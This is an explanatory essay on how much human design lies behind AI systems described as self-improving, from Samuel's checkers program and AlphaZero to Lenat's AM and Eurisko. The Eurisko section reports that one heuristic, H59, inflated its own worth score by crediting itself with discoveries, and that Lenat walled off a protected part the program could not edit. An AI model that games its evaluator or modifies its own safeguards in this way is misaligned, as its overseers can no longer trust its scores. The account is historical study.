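# How much human design remains in AI systems said to improve themselves

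## What a self-improving system is made of, and which parts people supply

A self-improving AI system is a program that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers might write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing an adult mind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) counts this among the first sketches of the idea. Since then researchers have built programs that learn board games by playing against themselves, programs that evolve other programs, and agents that rewrite their own code. In all of them, people made some of the parts and the program changed others. So when a system is said to have improved itself, it is fair to ask who made the parts that did the improving.

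In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". An evaluator is whatever scores a candidate change, such as a test suite, a game result, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. Recursive self-improvement is narrower, because each gain must also make the system better at producing further gains. In Yampolskiy's words, the system "gets better at getting better".

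*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves "true" self-improvement for systems that inspect and rewrite their own logic or learning algorithms. It classes the early learning programs of the 1950s as mere learners because their behaviour changed while their learning rules stayed fixed. This is somewhat inconsistent with the survey's formal definition for modern agents, which includes any update that the system itself brings about, even to a prompt. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers all the candidate systems and leaves open which of their parts changed.

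Human design is what people fix before a run starts: the goal, the tasks, the starting program, and the rules of the loop. Human steering is what they do during the run and after it, when they intervene, restart, tune, or choose which results to keep and report. Anyone can read the design in the code, but steering often leaves no trace there. For example, the code doesn't show that a researcher abandoned three failed runs before publishing the fourth.

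### Seven parts, shown on a spam filter

A hypothetical mail filter gives every message a score from 0 to 100, using a fixed formula, and blocks any message that reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 80. A programmer supplies 1,000 old messages, 400 of them spam and 600 legitimate, and sets a penalty of one point for each spam message that gets through and ten for each legitimate message blocked. In each round, the program flips a coin to decide whether to move the threshold up or down by 5, sorts the 1,000 messages again and adds up the penalty. It keeps the new threshold if the total has fallen and otherwise goes back to the old one. It stops after 20 rounds.

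| Threshold | Spam let through | Legitimate mail blocked | Penalty at 10 points per blocked message | Penalty at 1 point per blocked message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 160 | 1 | 170 | 161 |
| 80 (start) | 120 | 2 | 140 | 122 |
| 75 | 90 | 3 | 120 | 93 |
| 70 | 60 | 5 | 110 | 65 |
| 65 | 45 | 9 | 135 | 54 |
| 60 | 35 | 20 | 235 | 55 |

The threshold almost certainly ends at 70, and the penalty drops about 21 percent, from 140 to 110. Nobody adjusted the filter while it ran, so in the plain sense of the words, it improved itself. Seven parts went into that result, and readers can look for the same seven in any system described as self-improving.

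| Part | What it does | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Scores a candidate change | The penalty count |
| Task data | Gives the evaluator something to score on | The 1,000 labelled messages |
| Search space | Sets which changes the system can reach | The 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100 |
| Proposer | Generates candidate changes | The coin |
| Acceptance rule | Decides which candidates survive | "Keep it if the penalty falls" |
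| Resources and stopping point | Limit how long the search goes on | 20 rounds |
| Choice of results to report | Decides what outsiders hear | The programmer's announcement |

The programmer supplied all of these parts. The program only ran 20 trials and chose one number out of 21.

The parts people supply determine much of the result. If the programmer had set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at one point instead of ten, the same loop, with the same coin, would have ended at a threshold of 65 and blocked nine legitimate messages instead of five (last column of the first table). If spammers started sending their text as pictures, which the scoring formula cannot read, no threshold would fix the problem, and the loop cannot change the formula.

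The proposer, however, matters very little. If the programmer replaces the coin with a rule that tries all 21 thresholds in order, the program still ends at 70. Experiments that remove, freeze or replace one component to measure its contribution are called ablations. They are the best evidence of who did the work in a given system, because without them we can't tell how much each part contributed.

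Reporting is the easiest of the seven to overlook. Suppose the programmer runs the loop on mail from three customers. The penalty falls by 21 percent for the first, by 4 percent for the second and not at all for the third, and the announcement reads "the filter cut its own errors by 21 percent". That is true for only one customer, but a reader would expect the same result for every customer.

### Improving the target and improving the improver

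A bit of notation helps with the recursive case. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, write one step of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

X is the target, the thing that changes, and k counts its versions. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the feedback, which is information about how well things went, from people, test outcomes or another model's judgment. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the equation, the improver uses feedback to turn version k of the target into version k+1. In the spam filter, X is the threshold, which starts at 80 (X⁽⁰⁾) and is 70 after two successful rounds. I is the loop around the threshold, and it stays the same in every round.

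The k on the I allows the improver itself to change, which never happens in the filter. Liu and colleagues list the improver among the possible targets, along with a system's outputs, model, surrounding software and environment. For example, the program could halve its own step size whenever six proposals in a row fail. When stuck at 70, it could then try 72.5, which was out of reach before. Part of I would now be editable, but the programmer wrote the halving rule, which is itself a second, outer improver that stays fixed. If the outer rule were made editable too, something would have to edit it. Either the chain ends in a rule that people wrote and the system cannot change, or the improver has to work on its own code, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design of the 2000s.

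None of this changes Φ. A spam filter with a very capable improver would still learn what counts as spam from the programmer's labels. Whether a system improves its improver is a separate question from whether people supply its feedback, but it is easy to assume that a system that does the first no longer needs the second. The notation also has no symbol for the choice of what to report, since it describes only the run and not the people around it.

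How would anyone know that I had improved? A better X is weak evidence, because a fixed improver can turn out better targets for a long time. The direct test is to start the old improver and the new one from the same target, give both the same budget, and compare the gains. Liu and colleagues describe two comparisons of this type, with different outcomes:

- MetaRSI-v1 is a system that revises the policies by which it updates its data, its model and the software around the model. From the same starting point, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the next round and the unrevised one 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The cost of revising the improver came on top and was a separate item in the accounts.
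- AIDE² is a research agent that a fixed outer program rewrote over many rounds. Its developers then let the rewritten agent do the outer program's job and compared it with the original. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two stood at about 0.780 and 0.782, which decides nothing.

The MetaRSI-v1 result is evidence of a better improver in one setting, but not of acceleration, because the gain per round shrank along both paths. Yampolskiy describes an extreme case of the same pattern, in which a program that speeds up other programs takes its own source code as input. In his rough, illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent. After a few more passes it stops improving, even though it is working on its own code. Yampolskiy also does not count extra hardware as recursion. Buying more memory speeds a system up without making it better at improving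 itself, whereas engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify.

### From "intelligence explosion" to "self-reward"

The hope of acceleration predates all of these systems. In an essay published in 1962, the statistician I. J. Good imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then of a baby Newton (Good, 1962). They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, after which science would develop explosively. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version usually cited, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. It argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would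 follow.

In this picture, people contribute a great deal at first and then nothing. They build the first machine, which Good thought would require understanding more about the brain. In his words, "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The argument leaves out the evaluator, which has to establish that the second machine is better than the first. For general intelligence, that is much harder than counting misfiled emails.

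Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the starting machine "seed AI". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes it as an AI that its makers design to understand and modify itself, so that a modest beginning can grow into something far more capable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit Yudkowsky with establishing the modern meaning of recursive self-improvement, which requires the capacity to improve to grow, not just scores on a task. Yudkowsky expected that, early in the seed's development, programmers would have to supply simple, clear measures of performance for the small parts of itself that it could work on.

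Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical, with no working example. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues still found no deployed system that had convincingly achieved it, and noted that even the most sophisticated systems depend on outside benchmarks and human-engineered criteria.

The vocabulary has also spread to much more modest methods. Most current work uses language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. "Self-refine" usually means that a model criticises its own draft and revises it. "Self-reward" means that a model scores its own answers and then trains on the scores. "Self-evolve" is used very loosely, but it often means that an agent changes its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that surround a model and let it act (many papers call this the harness). Chen and colleagues are right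 to complain that such labels lump together very different ambitions, and Ren and colleagues are also right that different labels hide mechanisms that are much the same.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to naming programs after what their programmers hoped they would do. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of a later essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. This advice also works well on the word "self". Some systems still look impressive when described this way, but the spam filter does not, since "The filter taught itself to recognise spam" becomes "G0034 flipped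 a coin 20 times and kept the threshold with the lowest penalty".

### Where the research of 2024 to 2026 sits

Chen and colleagues tried to organize the vocabulary by sorting 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026 according to what the system improves and its loop closure, the degree to which it proposes, checks and applies changes without human review.

| What improves | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
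|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use: outputs, scaffold, or weights adjusted on the spot | 393 | 74% |
| The model, through training on data or rewards it generates | 340 | 69% |
| The evaluator | 318 | 82% |
| AI research itself | 139 | 76% |
| Theory, limits and safety (outside the four categories) | 60 | 57% |

Loop closure has three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal picks the changes, and people audit the outcome and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. The spam filter has a human on the loop if the programmer looks at the new threshold before switching it on, and is a closed loop if not.

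Nearly all of the 1,250 papers belong in the middle and study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In the open-ended alternative, the system also modifies the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and nothing outside it stays fixed. Closed loops are rare in every column of the table, and the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement, a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, is among the rarest. The spam filter is therefore closer to the typical paper than Good's machine is, because its evaluator is fixed, its signal is automatic, and a person is still involved at the end.

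The counts are rough. The searches followed threads the three researchers had chosen, with caps that favour recent and busy topics, so the collection is only a sample. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, and a single annotator made the corrections. The totals include about 54 off-topic papers among the 379 that a second round of searching added. A second annotator would surely have moved papers between neighbouring categories, but would probably not have overturned a finding of "nearly all".

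Two other gaps are more serious. Neither axis measures whether the objective is right, so a system that improves steadily towards the wrong goal falls in the same cell as one improving towards the right goal. The sample also includes work inside AI companies only when the companies publish it, which hides the practices of the most advanced developers.

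## Programs that learn games by playing themselves: Samuel's checkers player and AlphaZero

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program can play thousands of games against itself and score every one without help. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used this in a checkers program he wrote in the 1950s. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better than its programmer.

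### The score and the 38 features

The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and assuming that the opponent would always find the best reply. It could rarely see to the end of the game, so it had to put a number on the positions where it stopped. That number was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each f compares the two sides on some other feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many kings it has in the centre. Each w is a weight, positive for features that help and negative for features that hurt.

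Samuel wrote all 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 on a reserve list. Many of the features were loosely based on what checkers experts look for, although Samuel tried and failed to program some of the experts' ideas. He came across other features more or less by accident. The program had to work out which 16 to use, which of them were good or bad, and how much each one mattered.

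Samuel's program could not change P, the piece-advantage term, because P defined its goal. Samuel noted that if the sign of P were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

### Learning against a copy, and what happened when learning stalled

For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Suppose Alpha scores a position at +3, and a move later, after looking further ahead, gets a score of +8. The later score is more reliable because it comes closer to the end of the game, so the first was probably too low. Alpha then gives more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it.

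Samuel noticed a flaw in this method. If the program only has to make its early scores agree with later ones, it could base them on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and its scores would always agree. The fixed term P prevented this.

The program also replaced features that were not useful. After each move, it gave a mark to the feature that had been least useful. After eight marks, that feature moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it. If Alpha won a game, Beta copied Alpha's scoring formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a formula that had stopped improving. If that failed, Samuel could restore an earlier version by hand.

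In a first series of 28 games, Alpha went from very poor play to what observers called "a better-than-average player", but it lost five of the last seven games and its weights kept fluctuating. Samuel found three causes. The program was learning the wrong lessons from its opponent's blunders, it was swapping features too often, and Beta could copy a bad formula after one lucky win. He corrected these problems, limiting swaps to one every 32 moves, and restarted with the features that had done well the first time. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two series are not fully comparable, because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the second, and an opponent that doesn't change is easier to beat. But the learning did become much steadier because Samuel had improved what the previous section called the improver, while Alpha's own learning improved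 the target.

Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features, but in 1959 he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported no progress. The list of features was still "man-generated", and the goal seemed as distant as before.

By then the program was learning mostly from people. Samuel had about 250,000 positions from master games put on tape, and the program adjusted its scoring to agree with the masters' moves. It could learn from 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with roughly one in actual play. Samuel also tried replacing the weighted sum of features with "signature tables", which grouped the features and looked up a value for each combination, so that a feature could count for more in the presence of another. He ran both methods on the same master games with the same 27 features, and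 measured agreement with the masters on a scale from −1 to +1. The weighted sum reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and stayed there through another 130,000. The signature tables reached 0.48, but this improvement depended on people designing a better formula.

### The Nealey game

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a later account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook won the checkers world title in 1994. According to Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and did not play in the top tournaments. Chinook's analysis rates the game a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave away a king. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed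 the chance to draw.

Nealey won a six-game rematch by post with one win and five draws, which left him and the program level over seven games. Samuel recorded that the program lost four games by mail to the world champion, Walter Hellman, and drew one hurried game against him across the board. Schaeffer instead counts eight losses in eight games against Hellman and the challenger, Derek Oldbury. The program's weights for the Hellman games came from about 150,000 master moves, so those games are a poor measure of what self-play had achieved.

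The single win over Nealey shaped the program's reputation for decades. Magazines were still calling computers unbeatable at checkers in the late 1970s, and in 1992 an official at a Canadian funding agency asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Samuel never claimed to have solved it. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* is more careful than the old publicity. It calls Nealey a "self-described" master and describes the program's later record as mixed.

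### Wiener, Samuel and what a machine can originate

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the checkers program as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and so had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. Wiener granted that the list of features was rigid, but he saw originality in the tactics and even in the weights. He feared that machines would act faster than people could understand them. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before anyone thought to stop it.

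Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right about the program's goals but wrong about its knowledge. The program tried to gain pieces because he had fixed the sign of P, the piece-advantage term, and learning could not change that. But in his 1959 paper he stressed that nobody had told the program the weights, or even whether each feature was good or bad. It learned to play better checkers than he could, so he could hardly have put that skill in himself. Crediting him with the knowledge because the weights followed from rules he had written would be like crediting whoever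 wrote down the axioms of arithmetic with every theorem about prime numbers.

The reply also doesn't address Wiener's practical point that a machine can do damage without any will of its own, as the bottle factory does. Samuel had seen a mild version of the problem himself when the program's weights fluctuated and he needed a series of games to find out why. Wiener did exaggerate how far this program had escaped human control, since Samuel could stop it, inspect it and restore an old version whenever he liked. The two never came to agree, and in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession".

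### How AlphaZero learns

Neural networks eventually solved the problem that Samuel could not. A neural network is a large formula with many layers of adjustable numbers, and its middle layers can learn to measure things that nobody specified. Gerald Tesauro built a backgammon network called TD-Gammon at IBM. According to IBM, it played about 300,000 games against itself in a month, and in 1992 it won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup event. Its stronger versions still used some backgammon features designed by hand.

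AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 after learning first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and beat that version 100 to 0. A few weeks later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It works like this:

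1. The network takes a position and returns two things: a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start its numbers are random, so both are worthless.
2. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, 800 times over. It favours moves that have a high p, that have led to good values so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π.
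3. The program picks a move using π and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the true result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves towards z and p moves towards π.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. If the network gives a move 10 percent and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60 percent, training raises the network's figure towards 60. The third term discourages very large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers.

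AlphaZero's training method is similar to Samuel's from 1959, in which the program looks ahead to correct its initial evaluation of a position. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. In that limited sense each gain helps to produce the next, as the definition of recursive self-improvement requires. But the search procedure and the learning rule never change, and AlphaZero's chess rating had largely levelled off by the end of training.

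For AlphaZero, DeepMind also removed the rule that a new version must beat the old one before replacing it. In Samuel's program, Beta copied Alpha only after Alpha had won, and AlphaGo Zero promoted a new network only if it won 55 percent of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays with the latest version.

AlphaZero trained a separate network for each of the three games over 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours. In that time, 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

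| Opponent, over 100 games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unnatural time limit of one minute per move. DeepMind ran a longer match under better conditions in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

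### What "tabula rasa" covered

Silver and colleagues describe the learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate, and explain that AlphaZero received "no domain knowledge except the game rules". It had no human games, opening moves or handwritten features, which is a real difference from Samuel's program and from Stockfish. But people still supplied a good deal:

- The rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, and which decided who had won.
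- The encoding of the board as a stack of grids, which for chess includes the recent positions, castling rights and repetitions, with 4,672 slots for possible moves.
- The tree search.
- The type of network, which was convolutional, meaning that it looks for the same local patterns all over the board.
- The settings, which came largely from AlphaGo Zero. Only the amount of random exploration varied, in proportion to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

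DeepMind's experiments with AlphaGo Zero give some idea of how much these parts mattered. They use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. With its search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The trained network alone, playing whatever move it liked best at first sight, rated 3,055. Two changes to the design of the network were worth about 600 points each. DeepMind also trained an identical network on expert human games, and although it was better at predicting professionals' moves, the self-taught player was beating it within a day. So the human knowledge of Go turned out to be dispensable, while the human knowledge of how to search and learn was worth a great deal. (The test without search understates this, because the network had learned from search in the first place.)

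In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim, because AlphaGo Zero did not learn tree search from data or discover convolution. People had built both in, much as evolution may build structure into a child's mind. On this view, the success of these programs supports building in the right machinery at the start, and gives no support to the idea that learning can do without it.

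The natural reply is that a general method differs from knowledge of a game. AlphaZero used almost the same search and settings for three games with very different rules, so these cannot have contained much knowledge of how to play any of them well. The network was not even well suited to chess, because pawns move differently depending on where they stand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, says AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

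This reply convincingly defends what Silver and colleagues wrote, but it doesn't answer Marcus on the broader question, because people still designed the method, even if it works for many games. The method also worked only for games in which both players see the whole board and the program can compute the exact result of any move.

### MuZero, and what passed to the program

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, no longer needs the rules to look ahead. It learns three functions. One turns the position into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes an internal state and a move, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third takes a state and returns move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on these predicted states. They need not resemble a board, because MuZero is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards correctly.

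MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games, for which nobody could have supplied a neat set of rules. In the board games, it still relied on an ordinary program that contained the rules. This program listed the legal moves in the actual position, carried out the chosen move and determined the winner.

| Part | Samuel, 1959 | AlphaZero, 2017 | MuZero, 2019 |
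|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as winning | People | People | People |
| Rules used for looking ahead | People | People | Program |
| Features of a position | People wrote 38, program chose 16 | Program | Program |
| Weights | Program | Program | Program |
| Form of the scoring formula or network | People | People | People |
| Search method | People | People | People |
| Learning rule and settings | People | People | People |

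Samuel's program already learned its weights in 1959. Later programs used neural networks to learn the features, and then also learned a model of the rules, so by 2019 nearly everything specific to a game was learned except the goal. People still designed everything in the last three rows of the table throughout those sixty years, although researchers have since built programs that search for network designs and learning rules.

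## AM and Eurisko: programs that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb

Arthur Samuel never found a way to make his checkers program invent its own features. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that started from elementary set theory and looked for new mathematical concepts worth studying, without a set problem to solve or an opponent to beat. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat's plan to write down whatever a researcher in elementary mathematics could reasonably know, run the program, and add nothing more. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was also meant to improve the rules it used to make discoveries.

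### AM's concepts, rules and agenda

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality. Each was a form with about 20 slots, for a definition, examples, generalisations, a score for its worth and so on, and most of the slots were blank. AM also had about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding something promising to do. Lenat supplied them all. Lenat and Harris (1977), in *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries*, give these examples:

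- If f is an interesting relation, look at its inverse.
- If some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, create a new concept for the overlap.
- If very few examples of X turn up, add the job "generalise X" to the agenda.

The agenda was a list of jobs in order of priority. A heuristic that proposed a job had to give a reason and rate that reason, and AM combined the ratings into a priority. Proposing a job again moved it up the list only if the reason was new. AM took the top job, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and went on to the next. For a typical job, it found about 35 heuristics that might be relevant, and about a dozen of them had an effect.

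Other heuristics scored how interesting a concept was. Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, gives the rule that an operation is more interesting if its results are the same kind of thing as its inputs. AM had no outcome, such as winning a game, to confirm that a concept was worth having. Instead, it scored concepts using rules that Lenat wrote based on his own taste in mathematics.

### From sets to prime numbers

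AM reached the prime numbers in four main steps:

1. Two sets picked at random are almost never equal, and a heuristic advised AM to loosen any test that rarely succeeds. As Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains, the test for equality picked an element of the first set, checked that the second set contained it, removed it from both, and repeated. AM dropped the check. The new test removes one element from each set at a time and succeeds if both run out together, which means that they are the same size.
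2. An operation called CANONIZE then looked for a way to rewrite collections so that any two of the same size would come out equal. It replaced every element with the letter T, so that (A, B, C) and (X, Y, Z) both became (T, T, T). According to Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, Lenat later renamed these "bags of Ts" as numbers.
3. Operations on sets now had counterparts for numbers. Union led to addition, addition led to multiplication, and the rule about inverses turned multiplication into "divisors-of", which lists everything that divides a number.
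4. Another heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | Examples found | What AM did next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Conjectured that there are none |
| 1 | 1 | Conjectured that 1 is the only one |
| 2 | 24 | Created a new concept |
| 3 | 11 | Found that all were squares, and created a new concept |

In its next job, AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors and found that every root had exactly two divisors, which means it was prime. For example, 169 has three divisors, and its square root is the prime 13. AM calculated that this pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the scores of the concepts involved. It did not prove the pattern, and it had no concept of proof. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, by looking at examples.

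Lenat's renaming was typical of what people did during a run. AM and Eurisko both contained a lot of code for naming new concepts, but Lenat says they often prompted a person for better names. McDermott's warning about names applies here, since "AM discovered numbers" sounds more impressive than "AM replaced every element with a T", but the name was fair because AM went on to find much of arithmetic using those Ts.

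The run took one hour of computing, during which AM carried out 200 jobs and tripled its number of concepts. Both Lenat and the program classed half of the roughly 230 new concepts as losers. Half of the rest were of marginal interest, which leaves fewer than 60 good ones.

AM then stopped making useful discoveries. Lenat had attached each heuristic to the most general concept it suited, and more specialised concepts inherited it. AM's definition of prime pairs went back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to union, so AM applied heuristics for union to prime pairs. Under one of these heuristics, a union is interesting if it has properties that neither of its parts has. For p + q = r, with all three prime, AM therefore looked for primes r with properties that p and q lacked, and this search produced nothing useful.

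AM soon began defining numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent. Lenat added some heuristics by hand, and the share rose slightly. He also gave AM a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, but it soon got stuck there too because it lacked heuristics about geometry. AM could add new concepts, but only a person could improve the heuristics that produced them.

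### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore rules of thumb as well. If the program stores them in the same kind of form as mathematical concepts, a rule such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try generalising it" can also apply to other rules. Lenat began Eurisko in 1976 and needed about six years to get good results.

Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) why the early attempts failed. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these were more than a page of Lisp code. Changing code this long nearly always made it useless. Lenat gradually split the two parts into many small slots with narrow purposes, such as one for whatever a rule prints as it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful rules. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about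 once for every seven heuristics it found.

In one of Lenat's examples, a heuristic called H12 had worked so often that another heuristic proposed generalising it. Eurisko did so by replacing an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version passed the first, rough test of relevance much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried each some of the time, and recorded how well they did. One rule, which forbade replacing AND with OR in the IF part of a heuristic, became permanent.

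Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so well. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This sort of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. Eurisko was designed to be editable throughout, but Lenat ended up creating a small protected part that the rest of the program could not modify, to keep the scores accurate.

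Lenat had also stored Eurisko's main control loop as data so that the program could rewrite it, but this always resulted in bugs.

In mathematics, Eurisko began with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed them, so people had already improved the program's heuristics before the run started. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. But none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

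### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko did much better at Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. The battles were tactically simple, so fleet design usually decided the winner. Each ship had about 50 settings with perhaps 10 values each, giving roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ones.

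Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, covering the weapons, the kinds of damage and how to simulate a battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the design the game's publishers had calculated to be best, and ways of changing it. At first Eurisko changed the design at random. After each simulated battle it compared the two fleets, wrote rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested these against earlier battles. The rules that passed guided later changes.

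The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of a few huge ones. It also had one tiny, agile ship that enemies could hardly ever hit. Eurisko came across this idea when a lifeboat survived round after round of a battle that its side had otherwise lost. Many of the program's best ideas were loopholes in the rules. For example, the first hit on a crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

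In July 1981 Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament in San Mateo, California, though he had never played the game. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle they sank 50 of Eurisko's ships and lost all of their own, and several players resigned early. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave the unhittable ship in front, repair the others and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered before either side fired a shot.

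The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove the loopholes. Most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still held, including one that recommended nearly extreme designs. It produced a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been enough time in the first year. Lenat withdrew after the organisers said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time.

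The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko had become better at designing fleets, beyond finding one good fleet. Lenat also knew the game better by then, so the evidence would be stronger if someone had run the 1982 search both with and without the heuristics from 1981. The Alignment Forum calls Eurisko "one of the first recursively self-improving systems", which reasonably describes what Lenat designed it to do. The record shows that some rules helped produce better rules or designs, but it shows no sustained run of improvements in which each made the next easier.

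### Where the 60 percent comes from

Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more computers. In the morning he deleted the heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The program had spent 1,300 hours on Traveller by the time he wrote his paper. At one check every 12 hours or so, he would have intervened about a hundred times. He concluded that "the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO".

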